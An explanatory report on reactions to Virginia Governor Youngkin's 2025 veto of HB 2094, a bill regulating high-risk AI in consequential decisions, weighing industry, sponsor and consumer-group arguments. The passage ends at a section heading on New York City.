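# Reactions to Governor Glenn Youngkin's veto of Virginia's high-risk AI bill, HB 2094

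## What HB 2094 required and why Youngkin vetoed it

HB 2094, the High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act, was a Virginia bill about companies that use artificial intelligence to make important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a home or a loan. Michelle Lopes Maldonado, a Democrat in Virginia's House of Delegates, introduced it in January 2025, and the state legislature passed it in February. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on 24 March 2025. If he had signed it, Virginia would have become the second US state, after Colorado, to adopt a comprehensive law on discrimination by AI systems, according to a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, *Comprehensive AI Bill Poised for Governor’s Signature in Virginia* (2025).

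Software trained on a company's past decisions may repeat any bias in them, even if nobody at the company intends it. HB 2094 would have let companies use such software, but would have required those that build or use it to check for this risk beforehand, keep a written record, and notify the people whose applications the software evaluates.

### Which systems and decisions the bill covered

The *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025) is the final version of HB 2094 that the Virginia General Assembly sent to the governor. It defines algorithmic discrimination as the use of an AI system that results in unlawful differential treatment or impact disfavouring a person or group on a protected ground. The grounds include race, sex, age, disability and religion, along with less familiar ones such as limited proficiency in English. The word "impact" extends the definition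 to systems with unintended discriminatory effects.

The bill applied only to consequential decisions, meaning those with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a consumer receives or is refused one of nine things: release from custody or court supervision, education, access to employment, a financial or lending service, health care, housing, insurance, marital status, or a legal service. Although the list included release from custody, a state parole board would have had no duties under the bill, because it regulated "persons" doing business in Virginia and its definition of a person excluded governments.

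The bill was also unclear about employment. It defined a "consumer" as a Virginia resident acting in an individual or household context, and expressly excluded anyone acting in an employment context. WilmerHale read this as an exemption for employers. Another firm, Ogletree Deakins, pointed out that the bill still listed access to employment among the consequential decisions, so job applicants seemed to be covered. The most likely reading is that the bill covered hiring but not the treatment of existing staff, though a court might have had to settle the question.

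HB 2094 defined a high-risk AI system as one "specifically intended" to make a consequential decision autonomously or to be a substantial factor in making one. An AI output counted as a substantial factor only if it could alter the outcome and was the "principal basis" of the decision. Critics objected to this test, and its wording was unclear. The bill defined principal basis as using the output to decide without human review or involvement, or without meaningful consideration by a human. For example, a letting agent's clerk might approve every rejection the software proposes without reading any of them. The bill would have covered the software as high-risk if a lack of meaningful consideration was enough, but not if human involvement also had to be absent, because the clerk approved each rejection.

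The bill excluded other systems regardless of their role. These included any system intended for a narrow procedural task or to prepare for an assessment, and 19 listed technologies, from spreadsheets and spam filters to autonomous vehicles. The list also included chatbots that give information or recommendations, provided their terms of use prohibited discriminatory or unlawful content.

### What companies owed and what people received

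Developers, the firms that build or substantially modify high-risk systems, owed most of their duties to their customers. Before supplying a system, they had to give customers documents describing its intended uses, its known limitations and risks of discrimination, how the developer had tested it and acted to reduce those risks, and how to monitor it in use. They had to keep these documents current and update them within 90 days of a substantial modification. Developers of high-risk generative systems also had to make synthetic images, audio and video detectable as such. None of these duties required developers to reveal trade secrets.

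The deployer, the firm that uses the system to decide about people, carried the heavier load. It needed a risk management policy and programme before it could use the system for a consequential decision. It also had to complete an impact assessment before first deployment, and another before relying on a significant update. The assessment had to cover:

- the system's purpose and its foreseeable risks of discrimination
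- the steps taken against those risks
- the kinds of data going in and the outputs coming out
- the system's validity and reliability
- the monitoring planned after launch

The bill would have required the deployer to keep the records, including the raw data behind its performance tests, for at least three years after it stopped using the system. The deployer would also have had to make available a short statement of how it managed the risk of discrimination.

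The bill required notice to the person being judged no later than when the system interacted with them. The notice had to explain in plain language what the system was for, which personal characteristics it measured and how, why those characteristics were relevant, and what part humans played.

The bill would also have given a person who was refused a statement of the principal reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal, with human review where technically reasonable and practicable. These rights would have applied only if the decision rested on personal data beyond what the person had supplied directly. For example, a rental applicant would have received all three if rejected because of a purchased background report, but none if rejected because of answers on the application form.

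### The duty of care, the exemptions and enforcement

In addition to its paperwork requirements, HB 2094 would have imposed a general duty on developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A deployer that took reasonable care would have met this duty even if its system produced a discriminatory result, which makes the duty different from a ban on discrimination. Skipping the required impact assessment would still have broken the law, even if the system treated everyone fairly.

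Two presumptions made the duty easier to meet. In a case brought by the attorney general, a firm that had complied with its section of the bill was presumed to have used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. A system that conformed to a recognised standard was presumed to meet the bill's "related requirements", though the text does not explain which requirements counted as related. The two standards named in the bill were the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Following the NIST framework therefore supported the presumption of reasonable care only indirectly, by helping a firm show that it had met the section's requirements.

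The bill exempted large parts of the economy, at least conditionally. Insurers supervised by the State Corporation Commission were exempt. Telehealth providers and organisations subject to HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, were exempt when they used AI for administrative work or for recommendations that a clinician had to act on. Systems acquired for the federal government were exempt unless they were used in decisions about employment or housing. Banks, credit unions and mortgage lenders satisfied the bill automatically if a regulator's published guidance on high-risk AI applied to them. Because of a drafting error, the last sentence of that exemption breaks off after "such guidance or regulations", where one would expect a condition on how strict the guidance had to be. A firm relying on any exemption had to prove that it qualified.

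Only the attorney general could enforce the bill, and it created no right for individuals to sue. Each violation carried a penalty of up to $1,000, or $1,000 to $10,000 if it was wilful, plus legal costs. Before suing, the attorney general had to consider whether the firm could cure the violation, but giving it 45 days to do so was discretionary, as Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, noted. A firm that found its own violation had a full defence if it fixed the problem and notified the attorney general within 45 days, and otherwise complied with the bill. These provisions were to take effect on 1 July 2026.

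### How it differed from Colorado's law

HB 2094 was modeled on the Colorado AI Act, enacted in May 2024 as *Senate Bill 24-205* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024). That law was the obvious comparison when Youngkin made his decision, but Colorado repealed and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

Virginia's bill was narrower than Colorado's law in almost every respect. Colorado's law covered AI systems whose output "assists in making" a decision, treated every resident as a consumer, and applied to decisions about the cost or terms of a loan as well as refusals. It also required an impact assessment at least once a year and gave consumers an explanation and an appeal after any adverse decision, whatever the source of the data. Colorado developers had to report discrimination risks to the attorney general within 90 days of learning that a system had caused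 harm or probably had, while Virginia's attorney general could only request documents during an investigation. Faegre Drinker's *Virginia Legislature Passes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill* (2025) described Virginia's wording as more "industry-friendly", which seems fair, although Virginia added sexual orientation to the named grounds and parole and marital status to the list of decisions.

### The votes and the governor's options

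HB 2094 passed both chambers by narrow margins. Plural Policy's *HB 2094* (2025) shows that the House passed the bill by 51 to 47 on 4 February, the Senate passed a rewritten version by 21 to 19 on 19 February, and the House accepted that version by 52 to 46 the next day. Democrats held the House by 51 seats to 49 and the Senate by 21 to 19, according to Schmidt's *Democrats fail to override Youngkin vetoes in largely symbolic showdown* (2025). The Senate vote matches the party split, which suggests but does not prove that senators voted along party lines.

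The *Constitution of Virginia* (Virginia LIS) requires a two-thirds vote of the members present in each house to override a veto. With everyone present, that meant 67 delegates and 27 senators, but the bill had never received more than 52 votes in the House or 21 in the Senate. The House sustained the veto on 2 April. Schmidt reported that House Democrats tried to override 13 of Youngkin's 157 vetoes that day and failed each time, while the Senate took up none.

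Virginia's constitution allowed Youngkin to return HB 2094 with proposed amendments instead of vetoing it. The two houses can accept a governor's amendments by simple majority, and if they refuse, the governor can normally still veto the original bill, so he would have risked little by trying. Newsday (2025) reported that he proposed amendments to about 160 other bills that season. According to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services, he proposed to make a bill on minors' use of social media stricter by raising its age threshold from 16 to 18 and requiring platforms to switch off infinite scroll and auto-playing videos on minors' accounts. To some other bills he attached a clause delaying them until the legislature passed them again in 2026, but he proposed neither a delay nor any other amendment for HB 2094.

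On the day he vetoed HB 2094, Youngkin signed another of Maldonado's AI bills, HB 2124, which extended defamation law to realistic AI-generated fakes and made it a separate offence to use them in fraud. The Senate had passed it 39 to 0. Under the final clause of the Virginia General Assembly's *Virginia House Bill HB2124* (2025), however, the defamation and fraud provisions would take effect only if the 2026 session enacted them again. In the meantime, the act set up a working group, which concluded in the Virginia Office of the Attorney General's *Synthetic Digital Content Workgroup Report per Chapter 407 Enactment Clause 2* (2026) that prosecutors would find the new offence hard to prove and that existing fraud law already gave them effective tools.

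### The reasons in the veto message

Industry groups had asked Youngkin to veto the bill. His one-page explanation, *Governor's Veto* (Office of the Governor of Virginia, 2025), makes five claims, each of which could be right or wrong independently of the others.

Youngkin's main reason for the veto was economic. He wrote that the bill would undermine Virginia's growth, deter investment and new jobs, and stifle the AI industry "as it is taking off". He cited 10,000 new startups, thousands of technology jobs and hundreds of millions of dollars in growth, all of which Virginia had gained before the bill. His veto message contains no estimate of what compliance would cost or how many firms the bill would affect.

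He also argued that the burden would be "especially onerous" for smaller firms and startups without large legal departments. The bill's text partly supports this. HB 2094 had no exemption based on size, and a firm's size mattered only as one factor in the attorney general's decision whether to allow time to fix a violation. By contrast, Colorado's law made a deployer's size a factor in judging whether its risk programme was reasonable.

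A third objection, that a "rigid framework" cannot keep up with a fast-moving industry, is only partly right. The bill pointed firms to the latest version of the NIST and ISO standards, so that part would have changed as the standards did. But the bill fixed the definitions and the required contents of each document in statute, and unlike Colorado's law, it gave the attorney general no express power to write rules.

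Youngkin also said that many laws already protect consumers and govern discriminatory practices, privacy, data use and libel, but he named no particular statute. His claim is strongest against the bill's core concept, algorithmic discrimination, which covered only "unlawful" treatment or impact. A natural reading of "unlawful" is conduct that other law already forbids. The claim is weaker against the procedural requirements that were the bill's real additions, namely the assessment before use, the notice and the appeal. He did not identify an existing law that requires them in his veto message.

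Finally, Youngkin cited Executive Order 30, which he had issued in January 2024, in his veto message as proof that he supported responsible governance of AI. The Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Signs Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes standards for AI in state agencies, guidelines for schools, planned standards for police and $600,000 in proposed funds for pilot projects. Agencies must get approval before deploying an AI system and must attach a disclaimer when AI helps produce a decision about a citizen or business, according to Woods Rogers' *Overview of Virginia’s AI Executive Order*. These requirements bind the state government, which HB 2094 did not cover. The order may affect companies that contract with the state, but it sets no rules for private landlords or lenders evaluating their own applicants.

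## Why industry and free-market groups welcomed the veto

Trade associations and free-market groups had already made most of Youngkin's arguments in letters asking him to veto HB 2094. They argued that the bill would cost too much, that existing law already dealt with the problem, and that Virginia was copying the European Union. ALEC Action (2025), the advocacy arm of a network of conservative state legislators, also praised Executive Order 30. Testing the groups' main claims therefore also tests much of Youngkin's case, though the overlap does not prove that the letters persuaded him.

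### Requests before the veto, statements after it

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, testified against the bill on 27 January 2025, eight days before the House passed it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) asked Youngkin for a veto on 19 February, the day of the Senate vote, and the R Street Institute (2025) made the same request the next day. ALEC Action followed on 28 February. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, also sent a letter urging a veto.

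The bill also had opponents outside the right, including the Chamber of Progress, a self-described center-left tech coalition with no connection to the U.S. Chamber. Its head, Adam Kovacevich, called for a veto in a Cardinal News opinion piece, warning that the bill could turn Virginia from an AI hub into a "ghost town". The coalition's members include Amazon and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates*.

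Groups that welcomed the veto varied in how warmly they praised it. The day Youngkin vetoed the bill, Brianna January of the Chamber of Progress told CIO Dive that the growth of technologies like AI was "key to the Commonwealth's economic future". The Pelican Institute, a free-market group in Louisiana, called Youngkin courageous in *State Legislation on AI*. Americans for Prosperity's Virginia chapter also applauded the veto, but *AFP-VA Applauds Gov. Youngkin's Signatures, Vetoes on Key Legislation* (2025) covered HB 2094 and two other bills in a single sentence, in a list of 11 items that also included fusion energy and tax refunds.

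The software industry's main trade group was more reserved. In the Business Software Alliance's *BSA Statement on Governor Youngkin's Veto of HB 2094* (2025), Heather Curry thanked the governor for his "careful consideration" and urged caution in regulating AI. But Curry also credited the legislature with listening to stakeholders and said that the bill "focused on the right set of issues". Before the veto, representatives of Verizon and the Broadband Association of Virginia had told a legislative committee that they supported the amended bill, according to Andrews in *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it*.

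### What compliance would have cost

The best-known figure in the debate comes from a Chamber of Progress analysis, which Kovacevich wrote had found that compliance could cost Virginia's "AI stakeholders" $290 million, with further costs at each model update. CIO Dive dated the analysis to February. Neither account explains how many firms the coalition counted, what it assumed each would spend, or which version of the bill it used. The version matters because the Senate rewrote the bill that month.

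In the same article, Kovacevich valued Virginia's AI sector at $1.71 billion. The $290 million compliance cost would equal about 17% of that, but the two figures may not be comparable. He did not say whether the cost was yearly or one-off, or whether the $1.71 billion was revenue or market value. Part of the cost could also fall outside the AI sector, since "AI stakeholders" could include landlords and lenders that only use AI.

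A second figure, about a tenth as large, also circulated. After the veto, the R Street Institute credited the Chamber of Progress with an estimate of "nearly $30 million" in costs for AI developers. Ogletree Deakins attributed the number to "industry analysts" in the National Law Review's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Artificial Intelligence Bill HB 2094* (2025). The law firm Jackson Lewis gave it without a source in the National Law Review's *Virginia's Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025), in a paragraph about Youngkin's veto message. A reader could easily mistake it for the governor's own estimate, but his message contained no cost figure. The smaller figure may be the larger one with a misplaced decimal point, which would make it $29 million, or it may cover only developers while the larger one covers everybody.

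Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, another free-market think tank, explains in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025) that economists usually produce such numbers by estimating the hours of work per firm, then multiplying by a wage and by the number of firms. His example is California's official assessment of its new privacy rules. California's economists allowed 120 hours per firm for a risk assessment, at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768. For the rules on automated decisions, they allowed 240 to 360 hours of programming, or $21,874 to $32,810. They expected later years to cost 15% to 30% as much as the first.

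At those rates, $290 million would pay for the first year of compliance at roughly 7,300 to 10,100 firms. This is only a rough check because California's rules differ from Virginia's bill, but it suggests that the Chamber of Progress figure is not absurd. The figure's accuracy depends mainly on how many firms the bill would have covered, which is hard to estimate because the bill's "principal basis" test was unclear.

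Even official estimates of paperwork burdens are poor. Rinehart cited a 2018 federal review of 200 such estimates, which found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. Rinehart suspects that California's figures are too low, and tested them by asking three chatbots to estimate the hours. Two put the risk assessment at 400 to 580 hours in the first year. Chatbot guesses are weak evidence, though, and Rinehart called all of the estimates "heroic".

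The Virginia Institute for Public Policy gave different figures in *Virginia Bill Could Cripple AI Innovation, Putting U.S. Behind China, Warns VIPP* (2025). Caleb Taylor, its policy director, said small businesses could pay $10,000 to $500,000 a year and large corporations more than $10 million. He did not explain how he reached these figures, and he was speaking on 29 January about an earlier draft. The institute also warned of "devastating consequences" for Virginia's data centers, which it credited with 74,000 jobs. But HB 2094 set no rules specifically for data centers. Its duties depended on whether a company did business in Virginia and on decisions about Virginia residents, so a company could not have escaped them simply by moving its servers or engineers to another state. This also weakens Kovacevich's prediction that the bill would drive AI development out of Virginia.

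Renee Ding, who manages a fund that supports Democratic candidates, replied in Cardinal News to an opinion piece by tech representatives. She wrote that their figures "border on fraud" and that their research contained "made-up evidence", but she identified no particular error and offered no calculation of her own. She also read the bill as covering only systems that decide "with no human input". That reading could have supported a better argument, because far fewer firms would have had to comply if a court had agreed with it.

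The Virginia Department of Planning and Budget's *State Fiscal Impact Statement* (2025) estimated that enforcing the bill would cost taxpayers $425,475 a year from the 2027 fiscal year, to pay for at least two assistant attorneys general and one senior paralegal or investigator. The estimate did not cover what companies would have spent. Thierer (2025), in *R Street Testimony in Opposition to VA HB 2094*, predicted that enforcement would eventually need many more staff. He also complained, fairly, that no state agency had studied the wider effect on Virginia's businesses.

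The U.S. Chamber made the same complaint about small businesses in particular. It correctly noted in its letter that Virginia's consumer privacy law gives small firms explicit relief and that HB 2094 did not. It also said that 98% of small businesses use tools that are AI-enabled in some way. That figure is a poor guide to how many the bill would have affected, because most such tools do not decide who gets a job or a loan. The Chamber asked for an evaluation of how the bill would affect Virginia businesses because nobody had done one. The Pelican Institute later wrote, incorrectly, that the Chamber had "evaluated the consequences for Virginia businesses".

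Kovacevich and ALEC Action also argued that the bill would hurt competition. Kovacevich wrote that Google or Nvidia could absorb the expense while startups might not be able to, so the bill would protect the largest firms from challengers. This is plausible wherever compliance has a fixed cost, even if the $290 million figure is wrong. It applies less to a startup that sells software for uses outside the nine kinds of decision the bill covered, because that startup would have had no obligations under it.

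Jordan Crenshaw, who signed the U.S. Chamber's letter to Youngkin, later cited a Common Sense Institute projection that Colorado's AI law would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output by 2030. The Chamber then used a similar method to extend the projection to the whole country. Colorado replaced the law before it took effect, so nobody can compare the projection with the outcome.

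### Whether existing law was enough

Opponents meant different things when they said that existing law was enough. The U.S. Chamber wrote that lawmakers should rely on existing laws first and add new ones only where those fail. It complained that the bill did not fit with the Virginia Human Rights Act and that the General Assembly had not checked whether Virginia law already covered the harms in question. The Chamber did not check this in its letter either, so its argument supports studying the law for gaps more than concluding that there were none.

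Kovacevich proposed two different remedies in one paragraph, first writing that Virginia should "strengthen existing civil rights laws", then summing up his advice as "just enforce the laws already on the books". If the laws need strengthening, enforcing them as they stand is not enough. Thierer was more definite, telling legislators that Virginia's code already forbids discrimination in employment, housing and public accommodations, and that any algorithmic discrimination is therefore "already flatly illegal". R Street preferred narrow amendments if gaps appeared.

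FIRE, a free-speech organisation, offered the best evidence for the argument that governing AI doesn't require new laws. In *AI is new — the laws that govern it don't have to be*, it listed guidance from officials in California, New Jersey, Oregon and Massachusetts on how their existing laws apply to AI. It also noted that the Texas attorney general was already settling cases under consumer protection law over the misuse of AI products.

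Supporters of HB 2094 could accept most of this. In *Virginia's Artificial Intelligence Bill Nears the Finish Line*, the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon described the bill's target as "already unlawful" discrimination. The main disagreement is over whether people can use existing law. People need a reason to suspect discrimination before they can complain of it. A tenant who receives a one-line rejection may not know that software scored the application, let alone which personal characteristics it measured. HB 2094 would have required the landlord to disclose both.

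Even a rejected tenant who knows that software was used may not be able to detect discrimination, because the tenant sees one decision and a pattern may show up only across thousands. Andrews reported January's related point that it is often hard to tell whether discrimination comes from a system's training data or from the person who signs off on its output. January therefore argued for the same remedies online and offline. This difficulty is also a reason to require companies to test their systems and keep the results, since the cause would be even harder to trace without those records.

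Here the bill would have helped the attorney general more than tenants, because a company would not have had to show its impact assessment to the people it rejected. Requiring notice also has limits. Colorado adopted disclosure rules in 2026, after the Chamber of Progress and others had urged it to drop mandatory audits, and Bloomberg Government wrote that it was unclear how well such rules would prevent "unseen discrimination".

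FIRE also had a separate constitutional objection. It feared that a duty of reasonable care would push developers to weaken their models to avoid any output a regulator might call discriminatory. That concern applies best to general-purpose chatbots, most of which HB 2094 excluded. FIRE also said that a federal court had struck down similar reporting requirements in another context. No court will rule on HB 2094's requirements, because the bill never became law.

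### Whether Virginia copied the European Union

NetChoice told Youngkin that HB 2094 adopted "a restrictive regulatory model found in the European Union". R Street called that model "failed" and wrote that the bill "essentially builds on" it. As evidence of failure, Thierer cited the fact that 19 of the world's 25 largest digital companies are American and only two are European. The EU's AI Act was too new in 2025 to have caused that gap. The comparison is at most evidence against older European rules, such as the 2018 data protection regulation, and the many other differences between Europe and America could also explain the gap.

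Laura Caroli, a former policy adviser at the European Parliament, compared HB 2094 with the EU's AI Act in *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed, What's Next for State-Level AI*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Both texts take their definition of an AI system from the OECD. HB 2094 also used the same four tests as the AI Act for deciding that a system is not high-risk, such as whether it performs a narrow procedural task. Its rules on labelling synthetic content were so close to the Act's that Caroli thought the drafters had "cribbed" them.

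Some of this borrowing helped companies. The four tests excluded systems from the bill, and Colorado's law had only two of them. The shared definition instead broadened the bill's reach, because Virginia left out a sentence about how systems vary in autonomy and adaptiveness. Caroli thought the omission could have brought in decades-old software that the EU would not count as AI. ALEC Action therefore had some basis for calling the definition too broad, but not for claiming that the bill threatened to cover "nearly all modern computing software" that uses algorithms.

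The differences were much larger, by Caroli's count:

| | EU AI Act | HB 2094 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | almost 90,000 words | about 6,000 words |
| High-risk uses | more than 40, plus 20 types of product | nine kinds of decision |
| Developers' duties | nine requirements for each system, ten for the company | two |
| Deployers' duties | four | three |
| Fines | up to €15 million for breaches of high-risk duties | up to $10,000 per violation |

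The kind of duty matters more than the number, since a single duty, such as Virginia's impact assessment, can involve a lot of work. The EU's AI Act is a product safety law, so a company with ten high-risk systems must make each of them meet technical standards for accuracy, cybersecurity and record-keeping. HB 2094 would have regulated companies' conduct and set no such standards for their software. European authorities can also inspect a company unannounced and take a system off the market. A company would have had to commit more than a thousand wilful violations in Virginia to owe as much in fines as the EU can impose for one breach.

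R Street's more modest claim, that both laws apply before anyone has proved harm, was better supported. HB 2094 did require a company to complete an assessment before first using a system. But Thierer then described a "highly politicized permitting process", and after the veto R Street wrote of similar state bills that officials "must determine which AI innovations are allowed to go to market". HB 2094, as passed, left the assessment to the company and required no permit or official approval.

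Caroli's account of the veto is less reliable than her comparison, because she attributed the veto partly to "the state's Republican majority" when Democrats controlled both chambers. In an interview reported in *Concerns over 'Americanized' versions of EU AI law overblown, EU's Caroli says* (Miller, 2025), she repeated that the similarities were superficial.

Caroli also criticized the bill, however. The AI Act puts most of its burden on the companies that build AI systems, while HB 2094 put more on the deployers that use them. Caroli thought this was backwards because deployers are usually smaller and know less about AI. She gave the example of a public school working through the fifty pages of the ISO/IEC 42001 standard. The example does not apply to Virginia, where the bill exempted government bodies, but a small letting agency would have faced much the same problem. Even Adam Cappio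 of the Transparency Coalition, who supported the bill, conceded that it might shift too many obligations onto deployers, though he thought them reasonable in practice. Caroli proposed a simplified assessment for deployers, whereas the U.S. Chamber, which shared her concern for small firms, asked for a veto.

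## Why the sponsor protested and consumer groups did not

Trade associations wanted HB 2094 to fail, but several national consumer groups had also asked Virginia's senators to strengthen the bill or vote against it, because they thought it would do too little. When Youngkin vetoed it, its sponsor protested, but two of the consumer groups made clear that they did not regret losing it.

### The case for signing

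Delegate Michelle Maldonado said she was disappointed by the veto, according to Pluribus News' *Youngkin AI veto signals growing anti-regulation push* (2025). She said the bill "would have ensured that artificial intelligence could not be used to discriminate" in areas such as housing, health care and education. This overstates the bill's effect, since HB 2094 would have imposed a duty of care, not a ban.

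The sponsor made a better case before the veto. Andrews reported that she told a Senate committee on 12 February that she had worked on the bill for more than a year with dozens of stakeholders, and that each had got some but not all of what they wanted. She told Pluribus News that the work meant balancing views that were "often diametrically opposed". In January she had asked for guardrails that were "flexible and breathable", according to Route Fifty's *These bills would regulate high-risk artificial intelligence use in Virginia* (2025).

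Maldonado seems to have expected the veto. The week before, she told the public radio program 1A that she was prepared to bring the bill back the next year. "We will try again," she said, citing social media as an example of what happens when lawmakers fall behind a technology. That example is a reason to legislate early, but not necessarily to pass this version of the bill.

The Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, also regretted the veto. Its co-founder Jai Jaisimha hoped that legislators would return to the issue with "renewed energy". When the bill passed, the coalition's *Victory in Virginia* quoted Jaisimha praising a clause that let a company reuse an impact assessment completed under another law, if it was reasonably similar in scope and effect to the one HB 2094 required. This would have lowered costs for companies already assessing their systems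 elsewhere, a saving that the bill's opponents rarely mentioned. The coalition's *Virginia Gov. Youngkin signs one AI bill, vetoes another* (2025) said HB 2094 had "bipartisan support", which is hard to reconcile with the 21–19 Senate vote and with Pluribus News's report that the bill passed along party lines.

Renee Ding, who criticized the industry's cost figures in Cardinal News, called the bill "thoughtful and narrow" and said Virginians deserved recourse when an algorithm made a mistake. Her examples, release from jail and legal marriage status, were poorly chosen because governments usually make those decisions and the bill did not cover governments.

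Few others protested publicly. Neither Pluribus News nor *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill* (Andrews, 2025) quoted another Virginia legislator or a civil-rights group objecting to the veto. The advocacy group Progress Virginia called that night's vetoes "disgraceful", but its list of the worst ones did not include HB 2094 or mention AI. The list included several bills protecting tenants and one that would have required places selling alcohol to provide free water.

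### Why two consumer groups preferred no law

Kara Williams, a law fellow at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), said in EPIC's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) that the privacy advocacy group was "pleased to see" the bill vetoed. EPIC thought it would have been "almost meaningless in practice". Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports, the product-testing nonprofit, told Pluribus News that legislators who wanted to protect their constituents "should be setting their sights higher". Neither group endorsed Youngkin's reasons for the veto.

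Both groups shared Maldonado's worry about the technology. In a letter to senators on 11 February, Consumer Reports (2025) described a résumé-screening program that had identified playing lacrosse in high school and being named Jared as the two best predictors of success at work. Consumer Reports had also surveyed 2,022 American adults in May 2024. Most were uncomfortable with every use of AI it asked about, including landlords screening tenants and banks deciding on loans.

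A Senate committee rewrote the bill the day after that letter. EPIC (2025) and the Consumer Federation of America then sent senators their own letter on 16 February asking for eight changes. The Center for Democracy and Technology and two disability-rights groups also warned before passage that companies could sidestep the bill through "numerous loopholes and exemptions", according to Pluribus News' *Consumer, labor advocates flag Virginia AI bill*. Most, but not all, of these objections apply to the final text.

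### Which systems could escape

Consumer Reports objected first to the words "specifically intended". It argued that a vendor could avoid the law entirely by marketing its product as "assisting" with decisions. Those words stayed in the final text. They do not specify whose intention counts, and a court could have considered what the software was built to do as well as how it was marketed. Still, the attorney general would have had to establish an intention, and vendors control their own marketing. EPIC's *Virginia Legislature Passes Weak AI Bill Full of Loopholes* (2025) overstated the point by saying that the bill covered only systems "specifically intended to autonomously make" decisions. The same sentence of the bill also covered systems intended to be a substantial factor in a decision.

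That second route was narrow, however, because of the "principal basis" test. The test's wording was unclear, and Consumer Reports also worried that companies would apply it themselves. Each company would decide whether its staff or its software made the decisions. If it decided that its staff did, it would owe no disclosures, and an enforcer would have little chance of discovering that it was wrong. Consumer Reports proposed covering any output that "assists in making" a decision, as Colorado did. Legislators kept the test but garbled its wording. The January draft, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2094* (2025), defined a substantial factor as one that "is" the principal basis for a decision. The final version describes a factor that "uses the principal basis".

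The bill also excluded systems intended for any of four kinds of task. Consumer Reports wanted all four exclusions removed, but they stayed in the bill. The group feared that a company might call scoring job or housing applicants a "narrow procedural task", a term the bill never defined. The exclusion for a "preparatory task to an assessment" looks like the bigger gap, since almost any score that an employee reads before deciding could pass as preparation. The rule that a company must prove it qualifies for an exemption covered only a separate section of the bill. The four exclusions were in the definition of a high-risk system, so the attorney general might have had to prove that an exclusion did not apply.

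EPIC said the bill exempted "entire industries, like insurers and health care providers". This was largely right for insurers. Whether it was right for health care providers depends on how one reads a badly worded exemption. It covered organisations that used AI in certain ways, such as for administration, so a hospital might have argued that one such use exempted it from the whole law. But the General Assembly also told courts to read exemptions narrowly, which would have favoured exempting only that use.

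The objection about workers was also partly right. EPIC and the Consumer Federation asked senators to remove the bill's exclusion of people acting in an "employment context". The final text probably still covered job applicants, but it gave much less protection to employees facing a promotion decision or dismissal.

### Secrecy, second chances and the duty of care

The bill's secrecy provisions improved slightly. The January draft let companies withhold any "confidential or proprietary information", and the final version added that state or federal law had to protect it. After passage, EPIC still said that companies could withhold whatever they "decide" was confidential. Its complaint about trade secrets was sounder, because a company could redact them even from the attorney general, the only official who could enforce the law, as long as it disclosed that it was doing so. Consumer Reports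 pointed out that the attorney general's office is not a competitor of any company.

Consumer Reports also wanted to delete the 45-day cure period, which it said would give companies perverse incentives. That complaint is somewhat weaker because the attorney general could refuse to grant the period. But a related defence, for companies that fixed their own violations, became more generous. The January version covered only violations the company had found through red-teaming, a form of adversarial testing. The final text accepted any method of discovery, although the company still had to show that it had mitigated any harm.

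The deepest disagreement was over the duty of care. Consumer Reports wanted a plain ban on discriminatory systems or, failing that, a duty of care without the rebuttable presumption. It argued that the bill treated discrimination by software as less serious than other discrimination. It also feared that juries would be confused if a company complied with HB 2094 but broke employment law, and that courts might eventually apply the weaker standard in civil rights cases.

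Under the bill's last clause, complying with HB 2094 would not have protected anyone from existing legal claims or limited those claims. An employer could not have defended an ordinary discrimination suit by producing its impact assessment and pointing to the presumption. EPIC was therefore wrong to say that the bill "restricts individuals' rights to sue," because it would have created no new right to sue and left existing rights unchanged. No clause could have stopped judges from borrowing the bill's reasoning, but the fear that they would do so was speculative.

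The presumption became easier to earn as the bill advanced. Under the January draft, a deployer would have needed an independent bias audit by a firm on the attorney general's list and would have had to give consumers access to the results of its latest impact assessment. Both requirements were gone by the time the bill passed. The final text also did not expressly require anyone to test for disparate impact, meaning whether a system rejects one group much more often than another. Consumer Reports had asked for that test before a developer could sell a system, but the bill required developers to describe whatever evaluation they had done.

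### A landlord's scoring tool

Imagine that a landlord in Richmond buys software that scores rental applicants from 1 to 100. The vendor sells it as "assisting" leasing staff. The software combines each application form with a purchased eviction record, and an employee rejects a woman who scored 41. The landlord or the vendor could have argued as follows:

1. **The tool is not intended to decide.** The vendor points to its marketing. If that works, the software is not high-risk, and neither company has duties under the bill.
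2. **The score is not the principal basis.** The landlord says that an employee reviewed the file. The attorney general could reply that glancing at a number is not "meaningful consideration", but would need evidence of what the employee actually did.
3. **The score is only preparation.** Both companies say that the software performs a preparatory task and the employee makes the assessment.
4. **No notice was due.** Even if the first three arguments fail, the bill required notice only by the time the landlord used the system "to interact with a consumer". The applicant dealt with the leasing office and never with the software. Consumer Reports gave almost this example in its letter and asked for clearer wording, but the final text kept the phrase.
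5. **The details are secret.** Because the landlord used a purchased record, the applicant is owed reasons, a chance to correct errors and an appeal. The landlord could still withhold part of the explanation as a trade secret, though it would have to tell her so.

If any of the first three arguments succeeded, HB 2094 would not have entitled the applicant to learn that software had scored her, what it measured, or that an eviction record counted against her. The bill also would not have given her the right to correct the record if it belonged to someone else with the same name. If only the fourth argument succeeded, she would have learned about the software after the rejection instead of before.

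A court might well have rejected most of these arguments, since the bill required courts to read its consumer protections broadly. But the landlord would have applied the tests first, in private, and the attorney general might never have opened a case without a complaint.

### Evidence from New York City

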